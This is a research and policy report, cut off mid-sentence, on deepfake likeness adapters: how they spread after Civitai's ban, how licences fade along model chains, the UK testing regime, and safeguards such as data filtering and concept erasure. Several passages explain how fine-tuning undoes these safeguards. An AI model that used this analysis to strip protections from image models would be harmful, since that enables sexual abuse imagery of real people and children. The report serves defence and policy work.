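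Civitai briefly let uploaders access their own files, but for everyone else the models seem to have disappeared almost immediately. Members of one Telegram channel urged each other to download as many as they could, then complained that the models had already gone. Some users had started earlier. They set up an archiving group on Discord before Civitai announced the ban, when it made its first policy changes and said it was under pressure from its payment processor. By 27 May the group had over 100 members, one of whom said that "many thousands" of models could not be backed up.

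The figure of at least 50,000 deleted models comes from Wagner and Cetinic's records, which they shared with 404 Media. Adding five months of uploads at December's rate to the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues found gives about 46,000. The two figures are close, so Civitai seems to have deleted most of the models that it or their uploaders had labelled as depicting real people.

Some of the archivists' copies went to Hugging Face, on pages with names such as "LORA" or "Test model". By July the Discord group had hundreds of members, who were still finding and posting deleted models. They shared software for copying files in bulk and used an outside index that listed each model's old name, sample images and links to one or more copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media's reporter found the 5,000 re-uploads by checking this index against Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models.

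It isn't clear how many people did the copying. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) reported that just a few Hugging Face users appeared to have uploaded much of the material. Wang and colleagues later traced 424 accounts, which suggests a larger group, though one person can run several accounts. Either way, far fewer people re-uploaded models than made them.

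Other users looked for a site that worked like Civitai, and many moved their models to Tensor.Art, which also lets people generate images (404 Media, 2025). In July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. More than a week after that report, Transformer found the models were still up. One was for making sexual images of an actress whose likeness looked teenage, and it had been on the site for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. The company removed some but left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had posted them. Its head of communications said staff were always working to identify content that broke the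 rules, and asked people to report any they found.

### What remained in 2026

Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from most of the accounts in the earlier investigation, including the model of the teenage-looking actress, but that most of the accounts still existed. The site also hosted other adapters for making sexual images of well-known women. One user had posted more than a dozen for people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. A month later, a European watchdog found that seven of nine popular image tools on the site would undress a woman on request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

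Transformer's examples show that Hugging Face removed files after journalists reported them, and that comparable files were still there a year later. Because the examples came from a journalist's search, they can't show how many such adapters remained.

Less is known about Civitai. In January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues reported that requests for real people, including explicit ones, were still on the site. They don't say how many were new and how many were old pages Civitai had never deleted. Maiberg pointed out that automated systems would struggle to recognise models of people who aren't well known, so the ban has probably protected film stars better than private individuals.

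The earlier counts would also be hard to repeat. Hawkins and colleagues, like Wagner and Cetinic, relied on Civitai's tags and flags, but an uploader evading a ban won't tag a model "Celebrity". A repeat count could therefore find almost no likeness models even if thousands remained. On Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues identified 197 likeness models from their names and descriptions in late 2024. That method would have missed the thousands of files that arrived the following year under generic names.

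Some of the activity may have moved to places that researchers can't see. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a policy brief on deepfakes of European parliamentarians, Shultz (2026) writes that production "moved into the shadows" after several large public sites closed or lost their domains. This is plausible, but Shultz audited only what was publicly visible. Hawkins and colleagues likewise left out models shared in private communities. One of the few figures available is the growth of the Discord group from about a hundred members to several hundred in two months, and not every member will have been trading files.

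There is better evidence that people are learning to make images for themselves. 4chan closed its busiest board for requesting sexual deepfakes in May 2026, the month the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duties took effect. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* examined the site's technology board from then until early September. Users there circulated dozens of guides with links to image models, adapters and instructions for running them offline. The guides rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but users who wanted to make such images often replied to them.

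Open Measures counted more than 36,000 posts on AI image-making. The count includes harmless uses and doesn't measure how many people made images. Hugging Face was among the sites these posts linked to most often. People who generate images in private still tend to get their models from public hosts, so removing files from those hosts can also affect private use.

### When storage and index are separate

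When an adapter was on Civitai, a moderator could open one page and see whom it depicted, what its pictures looked like and where the file was. After the re-uploads, this information was split between two sites. Hugging Face had the weights, often on a page with a generic name and no description, and the outside index had the person's name, the sample pictures and a link. Anyone who visited both sites could match the weights to the person, but staff who looked only at their own site would miss the connection.

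This makes complaints harder to bring and less effective. A woman who finds herself in the index has to ask a different company to delete the file, and explain why a page called "LORA" has anything to do with her. If the company agrees, the index may list another copy. Suppose that Hugging Face removes any given copy with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that it removes all m copies is

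dᵐ

With d at 70%, a single copy has a 70% chance of being removed, but three copies have a 34% chance of all being removed. The 34% figure assumes that removals are independent, which they aren't in practice. A host that searches for identical files could find all three at once, but a host that acts only on individual complaints will often leave a copy behind.

Taking down the index would leave the files in place, and anyone who had saved the links could still download them. But other people would have little chance of finding an adapter of a particular person among Hugging Face's two million or more models. This makes the index an attractive target, but it is easy to replace because it consists mostly of text, links and small pictures.

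Index entries can also outlast what they point to. More than a month after the seizure of a domain that had hosted many deepfakes, Shultz found that 47 of its pages still appeared in Google search results. Those pages held images, not models, but people could likewise learn from a leftover entry that a deleted adapter had existed.

The separation only partly explains why the files stayed up, because Hugging Face had other evidence besides the page titles. Transformer found folders of adapters with explicit file names, and one prolific uploader mentioned the archiving project in their profile. The index was also public, so Hugging Face could have used it to find the same 5,000 files that a reporter found. Civitai knew the hashes of the models it had deleted, and sharing them would have let Hugging Face recognise exact copies.

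Some files also contain evidence about their origins. Training software often saves the captions of the training pictures inside the adapter, where they remain if someone moves the file to another site. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most popular files on Civitai and could identify the captioning software used for about 11,000 of them. Among the files with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual term, and 5.6% had terms for sexualised depictions of children.

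Software usually writes these captions, and most of the identifiable ones came from systems trained on the vocabulary of an anime image board, which has many sexual terms. A caption can therefore be wrong about the picture it describes. It would still give a moderator a reason to look more closely at a file whose page doesn't describe its contents, though many files have no captions.

### Restrictions along a chain of models

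When someone re-uploads a file, the weights stay the same but the page that came with them is lost. The information on that page can also be lost more gradually, as people build one model from another. A developer might publish a base model with a licence that forbids sexual images of real people. Someone fine-tunes it, someone else merges the result with another model, and a fourth person trains an adapter for the merged version. Each new page mentions the restriction only if its author repeats it.

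Xu and colleagues found that restrictions on use quickly become less visible along chains of derived models. They mapped 1,033,781 links between models on Hugging Face and their direct descendants, and followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with restrictions on harmful use for up to ten steps. For each descendant, they checked whether the public record was good enough to decide if a restriction applied. After one step, it was for 38% of models. The share was sometimes above half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

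Open sharing does not have to produce this result. Xu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for Python software packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. They scored each package's licence from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strongly restrictive) and began with packages that scored 1. The average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The comparison is loose because software and AI licences restrict different things, but it suggests that explicit links between files help restrictions last.

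A host could require such links, and Xu and colleagues simulated several rules. Under one, a model with no stated licence takes on the strictest licence among its parents. When the host applied this rule to fewer than half of the unlabelled models, the record remained useful for the same number of steps as before. Many of those models had no ancestor with a clear licence to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, this rule extended the useful record from seven steps to about twenty on average, although the result varied widely between simulations.

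The rules would probably do less for adapters of real people. Xu and colleagues reconstructed the links from model pages, tags and repository names. A re-upload called "Test model" with an empty page has no visible parent, so a rule based on inheritance can't be applied to it. A mandatory declaration would at least give the file a restrictive licence by default, but someone who hides whom an adapter depicts is unlikely to fill in the declaration honestly or obey the licence.

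The study covers a single site and measures only whether a restriction is visible, not whether anyone obeys it or a court would enforce it. For image adapters, the findings imply that a warning on a base model's page can't be expected to reach people who download models derived from it. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a model's origins in the weights themselves, or in a registry that the host maintains, so that the record doesn't depend on what each uploader writes.

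## Controls on the release of base models

A developer has far more control over a base model before anyone else has the weights than afterwards. It can keep the weights on its own servers, give them to a few people it trusts, or publish them with or without conditions. The choice affects every later adapter, because nobody can train an adapter for a model, or run one privately, without the model's weights.

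### The release options

The options differ mainly in what the developer can still do once other people are using the model. Many releases combine several of them.

| Option | What the developer can still do | Effect on later fine-tuning | What ends if a copy leaks or someone re-posts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service-only access | Refuse prompts, inspect pictures, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Happens only on the developer's servers, if at all | All control over the leaked copy; control over the service continues |
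| Vetted access | Choose who receives the weights and hold them to a contract | The contract can forbid it, but a recipient who has the file can do it anyway | The limit on who has the model; a claim against the person who leaked it may remain |
| Staged release | Delay or cancel the next stage | Depends on the current stage | The chance to stop before full release |
| Gated download | Turn away new applicants and contact earlier ones | None after the download | The record of who has a copy |
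| Open download under a use-restricting licence | Take legal action over a breach | Makes some uses a breach without preventing them | Often the link between the file and its terms |
| Unrestricted release | Publish advice or a better version | None | Nothing, since the developer kept no control |

A developer can reliably prevent private fine-tuning only by keeping its model closed and offering access as a service. If it sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI has done, it can inspect the training pictures, and Casper and colleagues add that it can check who its customers are. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, notes in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that people can still get round a closed model's safeguards with prompts and sometimes with fine-tuning. But the developer can then correct the model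 for every user at once.

Vetted access depends on nobody leaking the file. If, for illustration, each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and more than 99% with 500. Vetting therefore suits a few research groups better than thousands of hobbyists. A developer can lower the risk by letting researchers work with the weights on machines it controls.

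In a staged release, the developer typically offers the model as a service, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later. This helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage. It can also miss the main danger, because the developer won't see what adapters would do to the model if customers can't load their own. Black Forest Labs released the hosted and downloadable versions of FLUX.2 together, according to TestingCatalog's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 image models*. The hosted versions therefore had no public trial before the weights came out.

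A developer can also publish part of a system. Partnership on AI suggests releasing components such as training data or safety tools instead of the full weights. The FLUX.2 launch included a fully open-source autoencoder, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models*. The autoencoder compresses and decodes pictures, but it can't turn a prompt into a picture without the rest of the model.

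A gated download requires each user to sign in and accept terms, and sometimes to wait for approval. It may put off casual users and people who don't want to give their details. But one approved user can train an adapter and share it with anyone who has the base model, or re-upload the base model without the gate.

### How licences reach later models

A licence that restricts how a model may be used is meant to apply to every later model derived from it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which prohibits using the model to exploit or harm minors, among other things. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on recipients. But Xu and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, the public record often becomes too poor to show whether a restriction still applies.

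The European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, has not approved the non-commercial licence of FLUX.2 *dev*. A non-commercial term may be useful against a business that sells sexual deepfakes. The developer would need to show only that the business charged for using the model, which is easier than proving what its customers did with the pictures.

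Partnership on AI points out that typically only the rightsholder or someone acting for it can enforce a licence. A woman depicted by a likeness adapter can't sue under a term meant to protect people like her, though she may have other legal claims. She depends on the developer to sue, but it has lost nothing and would have to pay for the case. Partnership on AI suggests that enforcement may need its own funding, and warns that people can interpret a licence's terms differently.

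Re-uploading may also weaken the developer's claim. If courts decided that copyright does not protect model weights, a licence would be only a contract. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got a re-uploaded copy might never have agreed to the licence.

Companies are much easier to hold to a licence. A business that offers a model to customers has a name, an address and money to lose, and its lawyers will usually read the terms. A hosting site can respond to a breach by removing the file, without going to court. Partnership on AI suggests that hosts decide in advance which licences have terms clear enough to act on when a takedown request arrives. It adds that hosts enforce their own rules through user accounts, so they have more influence over people who upload models than over people who download them.

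Many makers also share their work where a developer won't see it. Of the 19 model makers whom Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models in private Discord groups, and six of those shared them nowhere else. These were mostly people with harmless interests, which suggests that private sharing is ordinary and not in itself a sign of abuse. The interviews also suggested that community norms influence makers' sense of responsibility more than formal policies do. A licence could still help by giving those communities a rule to repeat, but only if they want to follow it.

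Partnership on AI warns that strict terms may push users towards more permissive models, leaving the safest ones with fewer users and less investment. This is especially likely for image models, because anyone who dislikes the terms of a new release can keep using an older model.

### Dividing responsibility

A developer loses most of its control over a model at release, so others have to do some of the work of governing it. In April 2024, Partnership on AI and GitHub, the software-hosting company, held a workshop on how to divide that work. The resulting framework covers model providers, who develop base models; "model adapters", who fine-tune them; hosting services; and application developers, who build products using the models.

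Under the framework, providers should address NCII by screening their training data. Providers and people who fine-tune models should add filters, hosts should enforce rules on models tailored to produce NCII, and application developers should detect NCII and let users report it. A host that also runs models for its customers has some of an application developer's powers, including monitoring use.

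The framework lists 15 measures. Providers are among the main actors for 12 of them and hosts for five. People who fine-tune models are among the main actors for only one, which is adding safeguards suited to the particular use. This division is reasonable for businesses that customise a model for a legitimate product, but it fits likeness adapters poorly, because the person who trains one chooses whom to depict and may not intend to add a filter. Partnership on AI itself recommends treating recklessness and deliberate misuse differently, and expects that fine-tuning may need closer attention from policymakers as it develops.

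The division of responsibility also depends on people sharing information. Kang and colleagues found that individual makers were unsure how responsibility was split between them, the developers of their base models and later users. The makers generally supported rules against explicit harms but had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. A provider that had tested its base model thoroughly could help by publishing the results.

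### Testing before release

Black Forest Labs (2026) wrote in February that it evaluates several risks before each release, with a focus on synthetic NCII and CSAM. It said that it filters known CSAM and several kinds of nude and pornographic material out of its training data, and that its measures drew on advice from the child-safety non-profit Thorn and from American and British agencies. In March 2025 the company joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed. Membership gave it access to the charity's safety tools, according to *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025).

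These statements show that the company has a procedure, but not how well its models perform. Outside reports may not show this either. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* is based on what companies reported about themselves between April 2024 and April 2025, and Thorn states that it did not confirm, investigate or audit the information.

A useful test of an open-weight model must also include fine-tuning, because a model that refuses every harmful prompt at release may behave very differently after someone trains it on a few dozen pictures. Partnership on AI recommends that developers try to make their own model produce harmful output by fine-tuning it. It also reports proposals to hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because developers have fewer ways to correct open models after release.

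Testing whether a model can generate CSAM may itself be a crime. A developer can instead check separately whether the model generates nude adults and whether it generates children, then judge the risk that it could combine them. This avoids making illegal images, but it can't show for certain that a safeguard works on the combination.

### The UK scheme for authorised testing

British law makes it a crime to create or possess CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM. The Home Office wrote in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies therefore either could not legally test whether a model would produce such material or faced significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, they couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or confirm that a repair had worked. The Home Office described the same problem for NCII and extreme pornography.

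In November 2025 the government replaced the bill's power to authorise tests for CSAM with a broader one. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained that the new power also covered NCII, extreme pornography and other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers. The defence can cover testing whether a technology could produce prohibited material and investigating whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. A tester could therefore examine a suspicious adapter as well as a new base model. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable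 by a fine.

The UK government expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). It also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks of illegal material and to support the wellbeing of researchers, who may have to look at what the models produce. The government promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the House of Lords debate on 27 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Parliament must approve the regulations in draft but doesn't vote on each tester. The Home Office argued that it needed to be able to authorise testers quickly as technology changed.

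The bill became law on 29 April 2026, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reported, and the testing sections came into force on 29 June. These sections allow ministers to create the defence, but a developer that generates CSAM to test a model has no protection under the scheme until ministers make regulations and authorise someone. It is unclear whether they have done so yet.

The list of offences the defence can cover includes possessing a CSAM image generator and creating a fake intimate image of an adult. It omits the Act's new offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for generating intimate images, which a tester might commit by fine-tuning a model to see whether it could produce NCII. A separate defence for work to prevent or investigate crime could apply, and ministers can add offences to the list. Ideally, they would settle whether testers are protected before testing starts.

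The scheme permits testing without requiring it. A developer can publish a model that no authorised tester has examined, and a developer whose model tests badly has no duty under the scheme to delay its release. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The Act's criminal provisions on CSAM generators do not fill the gap, because they target people who optimise models to produce such material, not AI developers generally, according to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The defence also applies only to offences under UK law, so a developer working in another country could still be prosecuted there.

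### The dispute over openness

An authorised charity could download a published open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. Supporters of openness value this kind of outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best available. Researchers also need weights they can change to study whether safeguards survive fine-tuning.

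Weights alone don't allow a full audit, however. Stanford researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B because they could examine the dataset. The developer of FLUX.2 *dev* has released the weights but no list of the training data, so researchers can't check it in the same way. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers also need to be open about their methods and evaluations.

Openness also spreads power. A single company that trains a model, hosts it and runs the final product is easier to hold responsible, but it also controls what everyone may do with the model and how much outsiders can see, as Partnership on AI acknowledges. Open weights let other people build on the model, although a non-commercial licence reduces this benefit for small businesses.

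For individual users, the main benefits are privacy and control. Someone who trains an adapter on her own face at home doesn't have to send the pictures to a company. An artist can make lawful nudes that a cautious service would refuse. The persistence that makes harmful files so difficult to remove also lets the artist finish a project without worrying that a company will change or retire the model halfway through.

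The case against open release is that some of the resulting harm is severe and nobody can reverse the decision. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, but legitimate users go without the model until then.

Some benefits of open weights don't require immediate publication. Vetted researchers can often work with copies shared privately, and a hosted fine-tuning service would be enough for many artists. But users need to download a model to run it privately offline, or to keep using it if the developer later restricts access.

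### Marginal risk when older models are already public

People who defend a new release often point out that abusers already have Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The marginal-risk test takes this argument seriously by counting only the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes harm from older models and from models that other developers would publish anyway. If a new model generates images of people no better than SDXL, is no easier to fine-tune and needs a more expensive computer, its marginal risk is probably small. The marginal risk is higher if the model makes more convincing images, needs fewer photographs or runs on cheaper computers.

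Evidence from FLUX.1 suggests that a new base model can add risk even when older ones are public. Uploads of celebrity adapters to Civitai jumped when FLUX.1 came out, but some of those adapters may have replaced ones that people would otherwise have trained for SDXL. For example, if people made 1,000 abusive images a month with older models before a release and 1,100 in total after it, including 400 with the new model, the new model would account for 36% of the images but would have added only 100.

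Counting images isn't enough either, because some do more harm than others, and the total can fall while the worst material increases. The IWF found 14% fewer AI-generated abuse images and videos in January to October 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but 18% more in the most severe legal category, according to figures that the UK Government published with its testing plans. The figures cover only the items that the charity found, and they don't show which models produced them.

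When developers apply the test one release at a time, each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases can pass even if their combined effect is large. If each of ten releases raised harm by 5%, total harm would rise by 63%. Two rivals about to publish similar models can also each use the other's release to excuse their own.

If older models already enable most of the harm, they also provide much of the privacy, artistic control and research access that supporters of open release value. A fair comparison is therefore between the extra harm and the extra benefit of publishing the new weights. The alternative to publishing them is often to offer the same model as a service rather than abandon it.

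The comparison should cover new abilities as well as picture quality. For example, TestingCatalog reported that the FLUX.2 family can use ten reference pictures at once, so a user may be able to depict a real person without training an adapter. For someone who isn't famous and doesn't yet have an adapter made of them, this could add more risk than any improvement in realism.

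## Safeguards built into the weights

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to make its weights less useful for abuse. It can leave certain pictures out of the training data, train the finished model to stop drawing a particular subject, or prepare the model so that later fine-tuning works poorly. All of these methods change the weights themselves, so a user can't avoid them just by running different software. But anyone who has the file can train the model further, so a safeguard does little for an open-weight model if it fails under further training.

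### Filters that a user can leave out

Many open-weight releases come with separate filters for prompts and finished pictures. In the notation x = M(p, z), an input filter can block the prompt p before it reaches the model M, and an output filter can block the picture x before the user sees it. Neither filter changes M. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who can edit the code can remove the output filter, however accurate it is.

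Filters are still worth including, although on a private machine they protect only against accidental unsafe output. A business that runs the model for customers can keep them on. They also help people who don't want to see abusive material, because even a harmless prompt can sometimes produce an unsafe picture, as Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) note in *SPQR*.

### How hard is hard enough

Creţu and colleagues use a game, an idea borrowed from cryptography, to define what a successful safeguard must achieve. The player starts with the published model M and may adapt it into a new model M'. The player then chooses prompts and starting noise and generates pictures until one meets their goal, which may be any picture of the prohibited kind or something narrower, such as the likeness of a particular child.

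A developer can't prove that every possible strategy will fail, and can't test them all either. It can ask whether a given strategy would take too long:

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, which is zero if the player uses it unchanged, and t₂ is the time needed to generate and check one picture. Q is the number of tries needed to succeed at least once with probability α, and t_max is the time the developer considers prohibitive. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example.

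Q follows from r, the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Q is the smallest whole number n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

Rearranging gives (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 1 − α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − r), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r)

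With r = 0.2 and α = 0.95, the right-hand side is 13.4, so Q is 14. Thirteen tries give a 94.5% chance of success, and 14 give 95.6%.

At ten seconds each, those 14 tries take less than two and a half minutes. For the tries alone to take 20 years, a safeguard would have to reduce r to about one in 21 million. That would be very hard to achieve even for a closed model, although the company running one can also close an account long before its owner makes millions of tries.

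For an open-weight model, raising Q isn't enough, because the user can change r. Suppose a safeguard reduces r to one in 21 million, but an hour of fine-tuning brings it back to 0.2. Q is then 14 again, and the whole job takes an hour and a few minutes. Only t₁ can still make the total large. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a defence for an open-weight model should aim for t₁ ≈ t_max, so that adapting the model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch.

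Even this condition understates what a safeguard must withstand, because it assumes that each user works alone. Once somebody has adapted a model and shared the result, t₁ for everyone else is the time it takes to find and download a file. A safeguard therefore has to hold against the most patient and capable person willing to share, and stopping the average hobbyist achieves little. Creţu and colleagues similarly note that people who produce CSAM may pool the cost of computing and may not mind waiting days for a result.

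### Filtering the training data

One safeguard is to stop a model from learning about a prohibited subject. For CSAM, removing every known abuse image from the training data is necessary but not sufficient, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to put the two together. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

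Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether this works. They started by comparing more than 20 automated methods for finding the children in a dataset, which used the pictures, the captions or both. The best method found 94% of the pictures of children in a benchmark of about 10,000 pictures, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Applied to the billions of pictures that developers commonly train on, a method this good would still miss millions of children. The researchers estimated that the best methods would take between 10 and 476 years to label a dataset of two billion pictures one at a time, though a developer could divide the work among many processors for some of these methods.

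They then used the Stable Diffusion design to train models from scratch on two datasets of about 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, with one model trained on each full dataset and one on a filtered version. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger.

The researchers couldn't lawfully test with CSAM, so as a harmless proxy they had the model combine a child with glasses instead of sexual content. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

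Filtering made the proxy only slightly harder to generate. Someone using a filtered model needed at most 12 prompts to have a 95% chance of getting a child wearing glasses. By the formula above, 12 tries correspond to a success rate of between 22% and 24% per picture. On the model trained with the larger dataset, automated help with the wording reduced the number of prompts to seven. Filtering had a clearer effect on apparent age, as raters judged the children in the pictures to be seven or eight years older than those from the unfiltered models.

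Fine-tuning removed most of the limited protection that filtering provided. The researchers trained each filtered model further on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The filtered model then needed only one more try than the unfiltered model with the smaller dataset, and the same number with the larger one. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years.

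They also adapted the models to depict three individual child actors, which is closer to what the maker of a likeness adapter does. The filtered and unfiltered models did not differ significantly in whether raters saw a child wearing glasses or found the child recognisable. This part of the study used only five raters, drawn from the researchers' own circle, and a larger study might have found a difference. But these results give no reason to expect that filtering would protect a particular child.

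To test whether a perfect detector would have worked, Creţu and colleagues chose a subject that could not have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon, appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains *gatito*, Spanish for kitten, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85. The model could already draw cats, cartoons and glasses, so fine-tuning had to add only the new character.

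These experiments can't show exactly how hard it would be to generate CSAM. A child wearing glasses is a simpler subject, usually with a visible face, and the test models were much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger training sets, because the filter would miss more pictures of children and the models would generalise better. They conclude that child filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

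Filtering also made the models worse at drawing some harmless pictures. On the larger dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures included children. When asked for a "mother", filtered models drew older women, and those trained on the larger dataset more often drew women and mothers in the style of a painting. A standard measure of overall picture quality changed significantly in only two comparisons, so a developer relying on it might miss these problems. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of the problems but introduced others.

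A broader filter can make it harder to get unwanted images by prompting. Creţu and colleagues cite Nichol and colleagues, who removed all pictures of people from a model's training data and then could not get it to draw a person. Few users would want such a model, and the Sprigatito test suggests that fine-tuning could restore its ability to draw people.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed pictures that a classifier rated as highly sexual from the training data. Li, Pang and colleagues compared version 2.1 with the older 1.4 on three collections of prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures, and counted a prompt as successful if any of five attempts produced one. The success rates fell from 40% to 32%, from 47% to 15% and from 85% to 21%. The versions differ in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole drop, but it probably made unwanted sexual images noticeably less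 common. The comparison tested only prompting, without any further training of the models.

Data filtering has looked more promising for language models. Casper and colleagues report that removing material on an entire scientific field can produce safeguards that last longer under fine-tuning, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. One plausible reason is that a field such as virology consists of many facts that someone would have to teach the model, whereas a few hundred pictures may be enough to teach it a missing visual subject.

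### Erasing a concept after training

Concept erasure starts from a finished model, so it is much cheaper than training a new one on filtered data. Gandikota and colleagues introduced one of the main methods, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, in 2023, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes its training objective as a building block for many later ones. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, written ε* here, and fine-tunes the published model so that its noise estimate for the unwanted concept c approaches

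ε*(z_t, t) − η [ε*(z_t, t, c) − ε*(z_t, t)]

The term ε*(z_t, t) is the original model's estimate without a prompt. The bracket is how the word c changes that estimate, and so the direction in which it pulls the picture. The new model moves the opposite way because of the minus sign, and η sets how far. A prompt that names the concept then steers the picture away from it.

Other methods replace the concept instead of avoiding it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes one that redirects the unwanted concept to a more general category, and another, MACE, that can erase hundreds of concepts using small adapters. UCE requires no training and directly calculates the change to the weights that carry the meaning of words into the picture.

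According to *TEA* (2026), methods that erase a concept by retraining the model often need a lot of computing and can spoil unrelated pictures. Methods without training need less computing but remain vulnerable to prompts written to get round them. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) also found that models treated for safety could still produce unwanted pictures and did worse on harmless ones. It adds that a model may build a harmful picture from concepts that are harmless separately. A developer can't erase all of those concepts without ruining the model.

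Erasure is particularly weak against further training on the erased subject. The objective above changes how the model responds to a word, but the ability to draw the subject may remain elsewhere in the weights. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few samples restored erased concepts, and takes this as a sign that current methods mostly break the link between text and image.

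In tests, erased models have shown very little resistance to fine-tuning. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on imitations of his work. The style returned within 100 training steps, and they judged the erased model essentially no harder to train on it than the original. Li, Pang and colleagues found that ESD's protection against sexual images failed after about two steps, and that of SafeGen, a similar method, after about ten. In the security condition, erasure can raise Q for people who only write prompts, but it leaves t₁ almost unchanged.

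Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in the erased subject, so it matters whether they can undo the safeguard by accident. Alam and colleagues applied 11 safety methods, most of them forms of erasure, to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless pictures. They tried training adapters, the cross-attention layers alone, and the whole model. Some of the models began producing unsafe pictures again, even though the new training data contained none.

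RECE, which builds on UCE, was the most or second most robust method in all three kinds of training, while FMN and AdvUnlearn were always the two least robust. Most of the methods stayed robust under adapter training, which changes the model least, so a hobbyist who trains an adapter on a harmless drawing style will often leave a good erasure intact. Training the whole model was riskier for several methods, and training on captions in other languages weakened most of them further.

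Someone who undoes a safeguard this way may not realise it. Picture quality improved after the harmless fine-tuning for all 11 methods, so the results would have passed the usual checks. Automated classifiers decided which pictures were unsafe. When Alam and colleagues compared them with human judgments on 250 pictures, the error rates were around 10%, which is accurate enough to separate the best methods from the worst but not to rank methods with similar scores.

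Most erasure methods also come from work on early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Haste Makes Waste?* points out that newer models such as FLUX are structured differently, so developers have to make the edits in other places. Alam and colleagues tested fewer methods on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 and found the same kinds of failure. Because so many adapters are built on FLUX, results from the older models are only a rough guide to what would happen now.

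### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training, which researchers on image models often call immunisation, aims directly at t₁. Before release, the developer rehearses the fine-tuning that it wants to prevent, measures how well the model learned the prohibited subject, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next rehearsal goes worse. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that achieve

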